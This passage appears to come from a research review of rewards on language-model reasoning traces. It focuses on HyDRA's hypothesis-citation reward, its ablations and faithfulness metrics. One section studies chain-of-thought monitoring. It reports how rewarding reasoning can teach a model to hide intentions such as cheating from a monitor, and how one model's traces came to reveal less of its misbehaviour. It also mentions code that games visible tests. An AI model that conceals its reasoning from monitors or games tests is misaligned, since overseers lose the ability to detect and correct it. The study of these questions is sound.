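An outcome reward gives a trace of several thousand tokens a single number at the end. Pan and colleagues identify this as the root of the credit assignment problem, the difficulty of working out which parts of an output deserve the reward. Rewards for individual steps provide more frequent feedback, which can improve accuracy. For the web-search agents trained with C-GRPO, answer-only training slightly lowered accuracy, while adding credit for citations behind right answers raised it.

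R1-Zero also started from a very capable model. DeepSeek-AI acknowledges that the base model's training data contained many reasoning traces, so reinforcement learning could select and strengthen existing habits. The same approach failed with two of the company's smaller models, with 7 and 16 billion parameters, which began to repeat themselves as their outputs grew longer. A 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics did improve, so size was not the only factor.

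Imitation worked better than reinforcement learning for a mid-sized model. DeepSeek-AI trained a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters by reinforcement learning for over 10,000 steps, and it scored 47.0% on AIME. A model of the same size trained only to imitate DeepSeek-R1's outputs scored 72.6%. HyDRA has half a billion parameters, so it may well need examples of how to compare explanations. Consistent with this, Nagar and colleagues' reward for visible steps helped only their smaller model.

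The learning argument is therefore strongest for large models on problems with checkable answers. For a small model that names emotions, it justifies testing the citation term against an outcome reward, but not assuming that the outcome reward will work better.

### Reasoning as evidence about a model

The oversight argument concerns what people can learn from a trace. A chain-of-thought monitor automatically reads a model's reasoning and flags signs of harmful behaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) explains why these monitors can work and why they may stop working. Its authors include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, writing in their own names.

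Their explanation starts with the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models. A transformer passes each token through a stack of layers, from bottom to top. Results from the upper layers can return to the lower ones only through the token the model writes, which enters the stack at the bottom on the next pass. A sufficiently long chain of reasoning therefore has to go through the text. On easier tasks a model can reason without writing anything down, although it often writes its reasoning anyway.

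A model can probably name the emotion in a short clip without a long chain of reasoning. If so, HyDRA's trace need not include the considerations that decide its answer, and a reader has to rely on the model's tendency to include them.

Under an outcome reward, training changes the reasoning trace only through the trace's effect on the answer. The trace can therefore contain things that the model has learned to keep out of its answers, such as an intention to cheat on a task. Korbak and colleagues worry that process supervision will make the trace less likely to reveal such things. They count rewards for valid steps, brevity, a certain style and the absence of offensive content as process supervision. In March 2025, OpenAI warned that penalising bad-looking reasoning can hide a problem instead of removing it.

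Rewards can also affect the reasoning trace indirectly. Training the answer to please people may change the reasoning, because the same network writes both. If human raters see the traces, their preferences about the reasoning can influence a reward model that later scores only answers.

Korbak and colleagues accept that process supervision might make models reason more safely, and say developers could reasonably give up a little monitorability for a dramatic improvement in alignment. They ask developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding how to train and release models, but they do not call for a ban on process supervision.

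They also warn that outcome rewards may not keep traces readable. Reinforcement learning on answers does not directly reward readable writing, and a model's language can drift. DeepSeek-AI saw this in a 7-billion-parameter model, which mixed languages more and more as training continued. The language reward stopped the drift but slightly lowered coding scores.

### What laboratories say about training on reasoning

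OpenAI has made the clearest public commitment. In September, Fortune (2026) quoted Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as saying that the company had worked to preserve chain-of-thought monitoring since its first reasoning models. Pachocki called strengthening it "a core goal of our current research program". OpenAI has also added monitorability results to its system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models, as Korbak and colleagues had asked developers to do.

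OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than the reasoning of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did. Much of the difference comes from Astra's shorter reasoning traces, more of which are empty or nearly empty. Astra is also better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and this ability grew during reinforcement learning. OpenAI reports this decline even though it is "fairly confident" that it put no significant direct grading pressure on the reasoning.

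OpenAI is still investigating the cause. The change coincided with a growing ability to complete tasks without written reasoning, which fits Korbak and colleagues' distinction between reasoning a model must write down and reasoning it only tends to write down. Leaving the trace unrewarded may remove one source of damage, but it does not keep the trace informative once the model can complete the task without it. OpenAI says it will not accept further losses beyond a certain limit without new ways to show that alignment carries over to new situations. It is also exploring training that encourages monitorability without teaching concealment, so its position allows for some training aimed at the trace.

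Developers can reward reasoning by accident, as Anthropic has. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had exposed the reasoning to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic seems not to have made avoiding such exposure a clear priority for the earlier Opus 4. Redwood Research also notes that Anthropic did not rely heavily on readable reasoning in its safety case, and guesses that these errors were not the main pressure on its models' reasoning.

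DeepSeek-AI deliberately scored some reasoning when it trained the final DeepSeek-R1, the best-known example of learning from outcomes. For helpfulness, it scored only the summary, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning, but for harmlessness its reward model scored the whole response, including the trace. Korbak and colleagues worry most about this second kind of reward.

### Does the worry reach hypothesis citation?

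HyDRA's citation term rewards traces that set out rival hypotheses, and so discourages traces that do not. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so a bonus for citing has the same effect as an equal penalty for not citing. OpenAI's warning may therefore apply to the term, even though it does not punish suspicious thoughts.

Some of those traces would be revealing. For example, HyDRA might write that the girl on the podium is crying, that crying people are usually sad, and that she is therefore sad. This is poor reasoning, but it shows a reader which shortcut led to the answer. If the other seven outputs in the group give the same answer but name two hypotheses, and all else is equal, the plain trace gets an advantage of −2.65 and each of the others gets +0.38. Training makes the plain trace rarer whether or not the model stops using the shortcut, so in this sense the model comes to write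 its traces in order to be scored.

A defender of HyDRA can reply that a required list gives a reader more to check. Someone who sees "sadness" and "pride" in the hypotheses block can compare the evidence for each with the clip, notice that relief is missing, and object if the decision does not fit the comparison. A trace without a required list might mention none of this, and GPT-6 Astra's near-empty traces show that unrewarded reasoning can give a reader very little to check. The citation rule also doesn't penalize anything else the model writes, so an embarrassing admission does not lower the score of a trace that names its hypotheses.

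The reply works when the trace is used to check an answer. A list of alternatives can expose a bad answer even if the model ignored the list, just as a doctor can use a colleague's list of possible diagnoses without knowing how the colleague arrived at it. The reply is less convincing as a reason to treat the trace as evidence about the model. If an unrewarded trace includes both pride and sadness as candidates, that is some sign that the model tends to look for alternatives. In a HyDRA trace it is a much weaker sign, because the model has learned that naming alternatives is rewarded. The worry therefore applies to hypothesis citation, though less strongly than to rewards that punish suspicious content. The practical danger is also smaller in an emotion-recognition model than in an agent that could do serious damage.

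One compromise would be to treat the list of hypotheses as part of the output, reward it there, and leave the think block unrewarded. DeepSeek-AI similarly scored only summaries for helpfulness. The indirect pressure that Korbak and colleagues describe could still affect the reasoning, because the same network would write both parts.

### Rewarding a trace for being informative

A 2026 result challenges the assumption that any reward on reasoning makes it less useful to a monitor. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward traces for carrying information about the output that follows. Their method uses no monitor's verdicts and no labels for bad behaviour, so the model gets no feedback about how to satisfy a particular monitor. For each output in a group of n, the basic reward is

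$$r_i = \frac{1}{L_i}\,\ln\frac{p_{ii}}{(p_{i1} + p_{i2} + \dots + p_{in})/n}$$

Here L_i is the length of output i in tokens, and p_ik is the probability the model gives output i after trace k. The formula compares the output's probability after its own trace with its average probability after all the traces in the group. Suppose the answer "sad" is one token long, and the model gives it a probability of 80% after its own trace and 20% after each of the other three. The average is 35%, so the reward is the natural logarithm of 0.80/0.35, or about 0.83. If "sad" is equally likely after all four traces, the reward is zero, regardless of how many hypotheses they contain.

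Anwar and colleagues concentrate the training on the least informative traces. They also limit how far the model can change the outputs that follow a given trace, which makes it harder for the model to give words a private meaning.

The method was tested on GPT-OSS-120B after the model had been trained to write shorter traces. A judge model scored each trace from 0 to 4 for legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning behind the answer). These measures come from *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025). Shortening lowered the combined score on GPQA Diamond from 3.79 to 3.48. The new reward recovered 56.3% of that loss and kept 80.2% of the reduction in length. On AIME problems, it recovered 23.6% of the loss and kept 72.5% of the reduction.

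In another test, the model's traces at first seldom showed when its code passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones. A monitor that read only the traces caught 1.4% of these cases before the new training and 37.4% afterwards, while false alarms rose from 2.9% to 3.9%. A control that simply rewarded longer traces produced traces of about the same length, but the monitor caught only 3.9% of cases. This weakens the claim that a required list helps a monitor only because it adds text.

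A trace can earn the reward by stating its answer, which makes the answer predictable, without giving an honest account of the reasons. The improved coverage scores suggest that the models did more than this, but those scores come from a judge model. The method also doesn't require rival explanations. It does show that the oversight argument cannot justify a rule against every reward on reasoning. Such rewards should be judged by whether they make the text more informative about the model's behaviour or only more presentable.

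### Where the two arguments conflict

The learning argument judges a reward by its effect on answers, and the oversight argument judges it by what people can still learn from the trace. Applied to particular rewards, they often give different advice:

| Reward or penalty | Learning argument | Oversight argument |
|---|---|---|
| Points for reasoning tags | Disputed: DeepSeek-AI used them, but they may limit variety | Little objection, because the rule ignores the text between the tags |
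| Points for keeping to one language | A small loss of performance for no gain in answers | Helps people read the trace, although it is direct pressure on it |
| Penalty for long traces | Saves computation if accuracy holds | Can remove what a monitor needs |
| Judge's score for steps, if it improves answers | Worth using | Still a possible loss to weigh against the benefit |
| Safety score that reads the trace | No objection unless it harms performance | The greatest concern |
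| Hypothesis citation | Unnecessary unless it improves answers | Weakens named rivals as a sign that the model considered them |

Format rewards illustrate the difference between objections about learning and objections about monitoring. The worry that format rewards limit variety concerns learning, and someone who wants to monitor the model has little reason to share it, since tags mark where the reasoning is.

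The two arguments differ most on what counts as successful training. DeepSeek-AI hoped that training without human examples would let a model find better, "non-human-like reasoning pathways". If such a model gave excellent answers but nobody could follow its traces, its training would be a success under the learning argument. Korbak and colleagues would still see the unreadable traces as the loss of a safety measure, even though the training never rewarded the text itself.

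## Do rewards for citing hypotheses improve the answers?

To find out whether a reward improves answers, developers have to train the same model with and without it. Liu and colleagues did this for HyDRA's hypothesis-citation reward, and nobody appears to have published a replication or a test on a larger model. The direct evidence therefore comes from one half-billion-parameter model, trained on 12,000 video clips and tested on another 1,200.

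The test clips come from MER-FG, a benchmark where models can answer with any emotion words. Each model gets two F1 scores, a coarse one that groups emotions into broad families and a fine one that uses narrower groups. Both run from 0 to 100.

### HyDRA against larger models

Liu and colleagues compared HyDRA with models that have 7 billion parameters, 14 times as many as HyDRA. The last column averages the two MER-FG scores and the accuracies on four other benchmarks, two for basic emotions and two for positive or negative sentiment.

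| Model | Parameters | Coarse score | Fine score | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyDRA | 0.5 billion | 55.5 | 30.5 | 61.5 |
| HumanOmni | 7 billion | 34.1 | 18.5 | 56.9 |
| mPLUG-Owl | 7 billion | 46.3 | 27.3 | 55.7 |
| AffectGPT | 7 billion | 45.0 | 28.7 | 55.2 |
| HumanOmni, HyDRA's starting point | 0.5 billion | 31.0 | 17.6 | 44.7 |

Liu and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to how HyDRA reasons. But HyDRA's 12,000 training clips, which the larger models did not train on, come from the same collection as the MER-FG test clips. The training and test sets share no clips, but a model can still learn what kinds of scenes and labels the collection contains. On three of the other four benchmarks, the larger HumanOmni beat HyDRA by 0.7 to 3.8 points.

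Training on one collection may not help much elsewhere. In *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a very small model on artificial puzzles of controlled difficulty. On difficulty levels that reinforcement learning had not covered, the model kept roughly 50–70% of its gains in deduction, induction and analogy, but it did worse at abduction than before reinforcement learning.

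HyDRA's gains carried over unevenly to other benchmarks. It scored 1.0 and 4.6 points higher than its starting point on the basic-emotion tests, and 12.3 and 45.6 points higher on the sentiment tests. The 45.6-point gain accounts for almost half of the rise in the six-part average. These figures don't show how much the citation reward contributed.

### Clips whose cues conflict

HyDRA's format should help most when a face suggests one emotion and a voice another. Liu and colleagues therefore divided test clips into those with high and low conflict:

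| Model | Coarse, high conflict | Coarse, low conflict | Fine, high conflict | Fine, low conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyDRA | 54.8 | 55.5 | 30.6 | 30.1 |
| AffectGPT | 43.6 | 48.8 | 27.9 | 29.8 |
| PandaGPT | 41.2 | 45.4 | 22.2 | 25.6 |
| HumanOmni, 7 billion | 33.1 | 34.6 | 17.8 | 19.2 |
| HumanOmni, 0.5 billion | 30.9 | 31.3 | 17.2 | 18.5 |

HyDRA's lead over AffectGPT in the coarse score grows from 6.7 points on low-conflict clips to 11.2 on high-conflict ones, as the theory predicts. From low- to high-conflict clips, HyDRA's fine score rises slightly, but its coarse score falls by 0.73 points, more than the 0.48 lost by the small HumanOmni. Liu and colleagues' statement that HyDRA loses the least when cues conflict is therefore true only of the fine score. A small loss can also mean that a model makes little use of the cues.

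Liu and colleagues do not explain how they sorted the clips. They also do not report how a version of HyDRA without the citation reward performs on the high-conflict clips, so we cannot tell from the table whether citing hypotheses produced the advantage.

### Removing the citation reward

The ablation by Liu and colleagues is the closest test of whether rewards for citing hypotheses improve the answers. They retrained the model with one reward removed, and again with only one reward left. The average here is the mean of the two MER-FG scores.

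| Rewards used | Coarse | Fine | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 55.52 | 30.48 | 43.00 |
| All except citation | 52.65 | 27.88 | 40.26 |
| All except semantic grounding | 52.42 | 26.08 | 39.25 |
| All except accuracy | 50.46 | 26.35 | 38.40 |
| Semantic grounding only | 49.79 | 26.00 | 37.90 |
| Accuracy only | 49.27 | 25.73 | 37.50 |
| Format only | 47.93 | 25.67 | 36.80 |
| Citation only | 47.30 | 25.85 | 36.57 |
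| None (cold start only) | 45.91 | 24.22 | 35.07 |

Removing the citation reward lowers the score by 2.74 points, less than removing the grounding reward (3.75) or the accuracy reward (4.60). The drop is about as large as the average gain Salimi and colleagues got from their judge's scores, though on different tasks. The citation reward has a smaller weight than the other two, which may partly explain why removing it lowers the score least.

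Reward weights cannot explain the single-reward results, because GRPO cancels the weight of a reward used alone. The citation reward ranks last among these, only 1.50 points above the cold start. Even that gain is slightly surprising, since the citation rule contains no information about the clip. Citation seems to help more when other rewards encourage the model to describe the scene accurately and choose the right emotion.

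However, the table covers only four of HyDRA's six reward terms. It omits the rewards for having all three blocks and for evidence consistency, and Liu and colleagues do not explain how they handled these two in the experiments. If they switched off evidence consistency together with citation, the 2.74-point loss reflects the removal of both rewards. If they left it on throughout, the "citation only" model was also rewarded for evidence consistency.

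Liu and colleagues also leave out two useful comparisons. They write that the model scored well without the format reward, but they do not give its score. They also do not report results for a model trained with only accuracy and format rewards, the usual alternative to rewarding the reasoning.

### Could the difference be chance?

Liu and colleagues report one result for each version, without error bars. Training involves random sampling, so a second run of the same version would give a somewhat different score. In *AffectGPT-RL*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained another emotion-recognition model three times in each of three settings, and the standard deviations of its scores were between 0.10 and 0.33 points. If HyDRA's scores vary as little, chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 2.74 points. But HyDRA's scores may vary more, because it is a smaller model and writes long traces,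 which Lian and colleagues' model did not do in those runs.

The complete HyDRA system had a fine score of 30.48, while the 14 other trained versions that Liu and colleagues describe all scored between 24.2 and 27.9. This gap is a reason for caution. Perhaps the parts of the method work well only together, or perhaps the main run was lucky. A lucky main run would exaggerate the drop in score from every removal, including the removal of citation, but it would not change the order of the three removals, because each is compared with the same run.

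Training length also favours the complete system. Liu and colleagues stopped at about 4,500 steps because the complete system's scores on MER-FG peaked there, and they used the same schedule for the ablations. A version without the citation reward might have done better with a different stopping point.

### Two hypotheses do better than one, and one does worse than none

Liu and colleagues also varied the number of hypotheses the model had to write:

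| Hypotheses | Coarse | Fine | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.14 | 26.88 | 39.51 |
| One | 49.24 | 25.50 | 37.37 |
| Two | 55.52 | 30.48 | 43.00 |
| Three | 54.48 | 26.05 | 40.26 |
| Four | 53.51 | 26.28 | 39.89 |

The model without hypotheses, which reasons in ordinary prose before it answers, scores 2.14 points more than the model that writes one hypothesis. Liu and colleagues call this a "confirmation bias trap" because a model that must choose one explanation at the start uses the rest of its reasoning to justify it. They think a second hypothesis forces the model to compare explanations.

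This is plausible, but the paper does not test it. A test could have given the model a wrong first hypothesis and measured how often it abandoned it, or counted how often evidence against the hypothesis appeared in its traces. A simpler possible explanation is that the model does worse because the format does not suit the task. With only one hypothesis, it has nothing to put under HyDRA's "Common" and "Differences" headings.

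Their explanations for the decline beyond two hypotheses are also untested. They suggest that a third hypothesis often repeats the others and that a fourth leads the model to invent details, since the clips typically last only two to five seconds. From two hypotheses to three, the fine score falls by 4.4 points and the coarse score by 1.0. They acknowledge that two may be too few for longer or more complicated scenes.

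Together, the two experiments are the best evidence for the citation reward. A model that writes two hypotheses without a reward for citing them scores 40.26, only 0.75 points more than a model that writes none. Adding the citation reward raises the score to 43.00. Writing hypotheses may therefore help little unless the model also learns to refer back to them. But Liu and colleagues do not specify which rewards they used for the model without hypotheses, so it may also differ from the others in its rewards.

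### Prompting, imitation and another training method

A developer could also instruct a model to propose and compare explanations without training it to do so. When Liu and colleagues tried this with the untrained half-billion-parameter model, its average score fell from 24.28 to 17.80. They conclude that the model has to learn the procedure through training. Prompting might still work with a larger model, which could follow complicated instructions more easily.

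The cold start raised HyDRA's score on this test from 24.28 to 35.07, and reinforcement learning then added 7.93 points. More than half of the improvement therefore came before the model received any rewards.

Liu and colleagues also compared three ways of using the full set of training clips. Further supervised training reached 37.46, reinforcement learning with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) reached 39.01, and GRPO reached 43.00. PPO is an older method that usually trains a second network to predict the reward. GRPO's 3.99-point lead over PPO is larger than the effect of the citation reward, so the choice of training method may matter more than whether the model is rewarded for citing.

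The supervised result is harder to interpret because Liu and colleagues do not explain what the supervised model imitated on the 12,000 reinforcement-learning clips, which had no example traces. If it had no worked comparisons to learn from, it was at a disadvantage.

### A similar task where reasoning did not help

Lian and colleagues' experiments are the nearest independent check, although they did not reward hypotheses. They worked on the same open-vocabulary task, with a cold start on 31,327 clips, reinforcement learning on 1,000 and a test on 532. They tried five rewards. Format and accuracy work much like HyDRA's terms of the same names, and the other three score the reasoning:

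- **Dual** compares the emotion words in the reasoning with the human labels.
- **Alignment** checks that the reasoning and the answer name similar emotions.
- **Perception** uses a judge model to compare how well the descriptions in a group fit the video, and pays the top half.

Of the five rewards, only accuracy and dual improved on the cold-start model when used alone, and both depend on the correct labels. Combining the accuracy and format rewards did better still, but using all five together lowered the score. Lian and colleagues think the rewards interfered with one another. HyDRA did best with all its rewards, so the two studies' results conflict on whether adding rewards for reasoning helps.

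Lian and colleagues then trained a version that gave only emotion words, without reasoning, and it did better than the version that reasoned. This result challenges HyDRA more seriously than the disagreement over rewards does, because it raises doubt about whether the task needs written reasoning. They suggest that their cold-start descriptions contained errors and that writing them interfered with the model's labeling.

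Those descriptions did not compare explanations, so the result does not show that HyDRA's traces are useless. HyDRA was also compared with a model that writes no hypotheses, but that model still reasons in prose, so the comparison does not show whether the whole trace helps. Testing HyDRA against a version trained on the same clips to answer immediately would show whether the trace improves the answers enough to justify generating it.

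### Rewarding the structure of an argument

In *TRACE*, Kim and Yang (2026) tested whether a reward for well-structured arguments improves answers to mathematics problems. Their Toulmin metric is based on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account of the parts of an argument. It is unrelated to ARENA, the retrieval method that also uses the name TRACE.

A small classifier gives each sentence of a trace any number of eight labels. Six come from Toulmin:

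- **Claim:** a conclusion or assertion.
- **Evidence:** a fact or observation.
- **Warrant:** the reasoning that connects evidence to a claim.
- **Backing:** support for the warrant, such as a definition or theorem.
- **Qualifier:** an expression of certainty or doubt.
- **Rebuttal:** a counterargument, exception or alternative.

The other two come from John Flavell's psychological work on how people supervise their own thinking. **Monitoring** is checking progress and noticing errors, and **evaluation** is judging whether the reasoning is correct.

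A fixed rule then scores the labels in two ways. One score, state validity V, is the average of how closely each sentence's labels match a permitted set. A sentence scores 1 for an exact match. Otherwise, its score is the number of labels it shares with the closest permitted set, divided by the number of labels that appear in either. The permitted sets are claim, evidence, warrant, backing and evaluation, each alone, and five pairs of them. A sentence labeled only as a qualifier, a rebuttal or monitoring scores 0.

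The rule also looks at every pairing of a label in one sentence with a label in the next. Moving from evidence to a claim is good, while moving from a qualifier to a rebuttal is bad. Other pairings are neutral. With g good pairings, b bad ones and n in total, the score is

$$T = 0.7\,V + 0.3 \cdot \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{g-b}{n} + 1\right)$$

Suppose the classifier labels two short traces about the girl on the podium as follows:

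| Trace | Sentence | Labels | State score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | She has tears in her eyes. | Evidence | 1 |
| A | Tears express sadness. | Warrant | 1 |
| A | So she is sad. | Claim | 1 |
| B | She has tears in her eyes. | Evidence | 1 |
| B | She may be sad. | Claim, qualifier | 0.5 |
| B | Pride could also explain the tears. | Rebuttal | 0 |
| B | She is proud but disappointed. | Claim | 1 |

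Both transitions in trace A are good, so it scores the maximum of 1. Trace B has a state validity of 0.625 and two good transitions, one bad and two neutral, for a total of 0.62. Trace A therefore scores higher even though it takes the shortcut. In one of Kim and Yang's examples, a model correctly rejects a rival diagnosis because the patient had no acute stress, and that sentence gets a state score of 0. The metric therefore tests the effect of rewarding argument structure in general, and it can discourage models from considering rival hypotheses, which HyDRA's citation reward is meant to encourage.

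Kim and Yang used the metric to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. They also tested the model on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions it had not trained on. All the reinforcement learning included a reward for longer traces, because the metric needs enough sentences.

| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74.75% | 55.80% |
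| Accuracy and length rewards | 77.86% | 57.93% |
| Accuracy, length and Toulmin rewards | 84.69% | 59.90% |

The Toulmin reward adds 6.83 points on GSM8K, or 90 more correct answers out of 1,319. On ARC-Challenge it adds 1.97 points, or 23 more correct answers out of 1,172, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Kim and Yang report no repeated runs.

The abstract describes the baselines as "accuracy-only", but no model was trained on accuracy alone. The baseline also had a length reward, which may have held it back, for example by encouraging unnecessary sentences on easy problems. If so, part of the Toulmin reward's gain might have come from undoing that harm. The Toulmin reward also depended on the accuracy reward. In preliminary runs without an accuracy reward, the model wrote either very short arguments or well-structured but irrelevant ones.

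The classifier limits how precisely the metric can reward good structure. Against human labels on 400 sentences, its average F1 score was 0.666 on a scale from 0 to 1. It found only 55% of the sentences that people had labelled as rebuttals. Kim and Yang consider this performance close to the best possible because people also disagreed about the labels, but they measured human agreement on a different scale from F1.

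The metric also had a correlation of 0.74 with accuracy across seven models and 39 benchmarks. This is weaker support than it seems, because the researchers chose the rules for good and bad transitions by picking the set that correlated best with accuracy on the benchmarks. Hard questions may also make models hesitate more and answer worse, even if hesitation does not cause the errors.

### Can structure alone improve answers?

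HyDRA gained a little from the citation reward alone, even though that reward is indifferent to the answer. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SARL*, found a much larger gain from a reward for the shape of the reasoning. They use an embedding model to sort the steps of a trace into groups, such as planning, calculation and checking. They then draw a link between two groups whenever a step from one directly follows a step from the other. The reward is

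$$r = \frac{C}{2} + \frac{1}{1+L}$$

where C measures how often groups linked to the same group are also linked to each other, and L is the average number of links between two groups. If a model plans, calculates and checks once each, the three groups form a chain with C = 0 and L = 4/3, which earns 0.43. If it then returns from checking to planning, the groups form a triangle with C = 1 and L = 1, which earns the maximum of 1.

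Training with this reward, without using correct answers, raised Qwen3-4B's average score on four mathematics benchmarks from 64.5 to 72.2, compared with 71.7 for training on correct answers. The traces also became shorter, so the gain did not come from writing more.

This makes it more plausible that rewarding form alone can help. But two other methods that used no correct answers reached 71.5 and 71.1, one by rewarding confident outputs and the other by rewarding agreement with the majority. Since these different signals work almost equally well, much of the gain may come from strengthening abilities the model already had. Wang and colleagues did not reward comparing hypotheses, and warn that a model could exploit their reward.

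In a study of scientific argument, the effect of a reward for using evidence depended on the task. In *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic*, Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona (2025) trained a 1-billion-parameter model with several rewards, including one for the share of the reasoning that can be traced to the source text, then removed the rewards one at a time. The first two rows below give F1 scores, and the last two give word overlap with a human answer.

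| Task | All rewards | Without the answer reward | Without the attribution reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether evidence supports or refutes a claim | 71.1 | 12.2 | 44.2 |
| Identifying an author's stance towards a reviewer | 54.9 | 16.9 | 50.7 |
| Writing a reply to a reviewer | 14.8 | 7.7 | 19.5 |
| Answering a question about a paper | 17.0 | 16.1 | 13.2 |

As in HyDRA's ablation, the reward for correct answers mattered most on tasks that require choosing a label. The attribution reward helped greatly with judging evidence, but the replies to reviewers scored better without it. Recognising an emotion from conflicting cues is more like judging evidence than writing a reply, so a similar reward may help there. However, attribution ties the reasoning to a text the model did not write, so the result supports HyDRA's semantic grounding more than its reward for naming hypotheses.

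## Does a cited hypothesis influence the decision?

Suppose HyDRA is given a video of the girl on the podium and lists two hypotheses, that she is sad (H1) and that she is proud but disappointed (H2). It rejects H1 and answers "proud, disappointed". The comparison may have produced this answer, or the model may have chosen the answer before writing anything and then added a comparison because training rewards one. The text could be the same in both cases, so a reader can't tell from it which happened.

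*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines a trace as faithful when it reflects the intermediate information that the model relied on to reach its answer. (Pham and colleagues used "faithful" differently, for a step that the supplied text supports.) Researchers can test for faithfulness in the first sense by changing a step that should affect the answer and checking whether the answer changes. *CASE* (2026) describes the ideal as a causal chain in which the question affects the answer only through the trace. HyDRA could hardly meet that standard, because it still has access to the clip when it writes its answer, so it is more useful to ask how much its hypotheses contribute.

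A faithful trace can still contain bad reasoning. "She is crying, so she is sad" is faithful if that shortcut really determined the answer.

Two studies from 2023 set the pattern for later work. Turpin and colleagues, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, put biasing hints into prompts and found that models could be swayed by a hint without mentioning it in their explanations. Lanham and colleagues, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut short or altered the models' written reasoning and checked whether the answers changed.

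### Measuring causal importance and sufficiency

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, turned the second approach into a score that they could track during training. Causal importance of reasoning (CIR) measures how much the probability of the answer changes as the trace gets shorter. Let p_k be the probability that the model gives its final answer when it has to answer after only the first k tokens of its trace, and let p_T be the probability after all T tokens. Then

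$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probabilities are:

$$\text{JS}(p,q) = H\!\left(\tfrac{p+q}{2}\right) - \frac{H(p)+H(q)}{2}, \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

With these base-2 logarithms, it runs from 0 for equal probabilities to 1 for the gap between 0% and 100%. Take two invented traces about the girl, each cut at four points:

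| Part of the trace written so far | Trace A: probability of its answer | Trace A: JS | Trace B: probability of its answer | Trace B: JS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 20% | 0.40 | 85% | 0.004 |
| First half | 20% | 0.40 | 90% | 0 |
| First three quarters | 60% | 0.09 | 90% | 0 |
| All | 90% | 0 | 90% | 0 |
| Average (CIR) | | 0.22 | | 0.001 |

In trace A, the answer becomes likely only as the reasoning proceeds, while in trace B the model is nearly certain of it from the start. HyDRA's citation term would still give both traces the same score if they cited H1 and H2 everywhere they should.

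Sufficiency of reasoning (SR) concerns what another reader can get from the trace. A program first removes the answer from the trace t wherever it appears word for word, which leaves t′. A second model, gpt-4o-mini, then follows the remaining text to an answer twice, once with the question q and once without it:

$$\text{SR} = \mathbb{1}\left[\hat{y}(t') = \hat{y}(q,t')\right]$$

Here ŷ is the second model's answer, so the score is 1 if its two answers match and 0 if they differ. Suppose a trace describes how the girl won a medal, holds it up with delight and regrets missing the gold. The second model may answer "proud, disappointed" both with and without the question, in which case the trace scores 1. If the trace contains only a plan to compare two hypotheses and choose the better one, the second model might guess "sad" with the question and find no answer without it, in which case the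 trace scores 0. Yu and colleagues call the measure permissive because a trace can score 1 even if it omits necessary steps.

The two scores can differ. A clear solution that the model wrote after choosing its answer has high sufficiency but low causal importance, and the reverse is true of vague notes that the model used to reach its answer.

### What training on answers did to the two scores

Yu and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-3B on each of 40 tasks, most of them puzzles and exercises in manipulating numbers, text or grids. The reward depended only on the answer. Causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. On 18 tasks, causal importance ended below 0.1, which means cutting the trace short made little difference to the answer.

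To check whether the model needed the reasoning, the team trained it again to answer immediately. On tasks where both scores had ended below 0.15, the version that reasoned was on average 5.3 percentage points less accurate than the one that answered immediately. On tasks where either score ended higher, it was 18 points more accurate. Reasoning therefore seems to contribute little to accuracy on tasks where both scores are low.

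Some of the traces show this clearly. On a task of rotating, mirroring and cropping a grid of numbers, accuracy improved while the reasoning shrank to a general plan with no intermediate grids. By the end of training on one logic puzzle, a Llama model of similar size was writing "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from its prompt.

Outcome rewards did not always have this effect. Causal importance and sufficiency both rose reliably on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On the hardest problems in the MATH dataset, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51, and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. Rewarding correct answers can produce reasoning that influences the answer when the model cannot learn the task without such reasoning.

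### Two remedies and their costs

Yu and colleagues then chose eight tasks on which both scores had ended close to zero. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model to imitate the reasoning, but not the final answers, in a few worked solutions by a stronger model, o3-mini. The table gives approximate scores after reinforcement learning.

| Example traces | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
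|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy also improved, from about 30% without examples to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets. However, this remedy requires a stronger model that can already solve the task.

The other remedy needs no example traces. The team added one of the two scores, with equal weight, to the reward for a correct answer. Rewarding either score generally raised the other too, and final accuracy stayed about the same. In three further runs with the causal-importance reward, accuracy rose more slowly at first but again ended near that of outcome-only training. On tasks that the model could hardly solve initially, the extra reward did not reliably help accuracy. It also made the wording of the traces less varied.

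Both rewards also require extra computation. The causal-importance reward requires the model to answer early at ten points in every trace, and the sufficiency reward requires two calls to another model.

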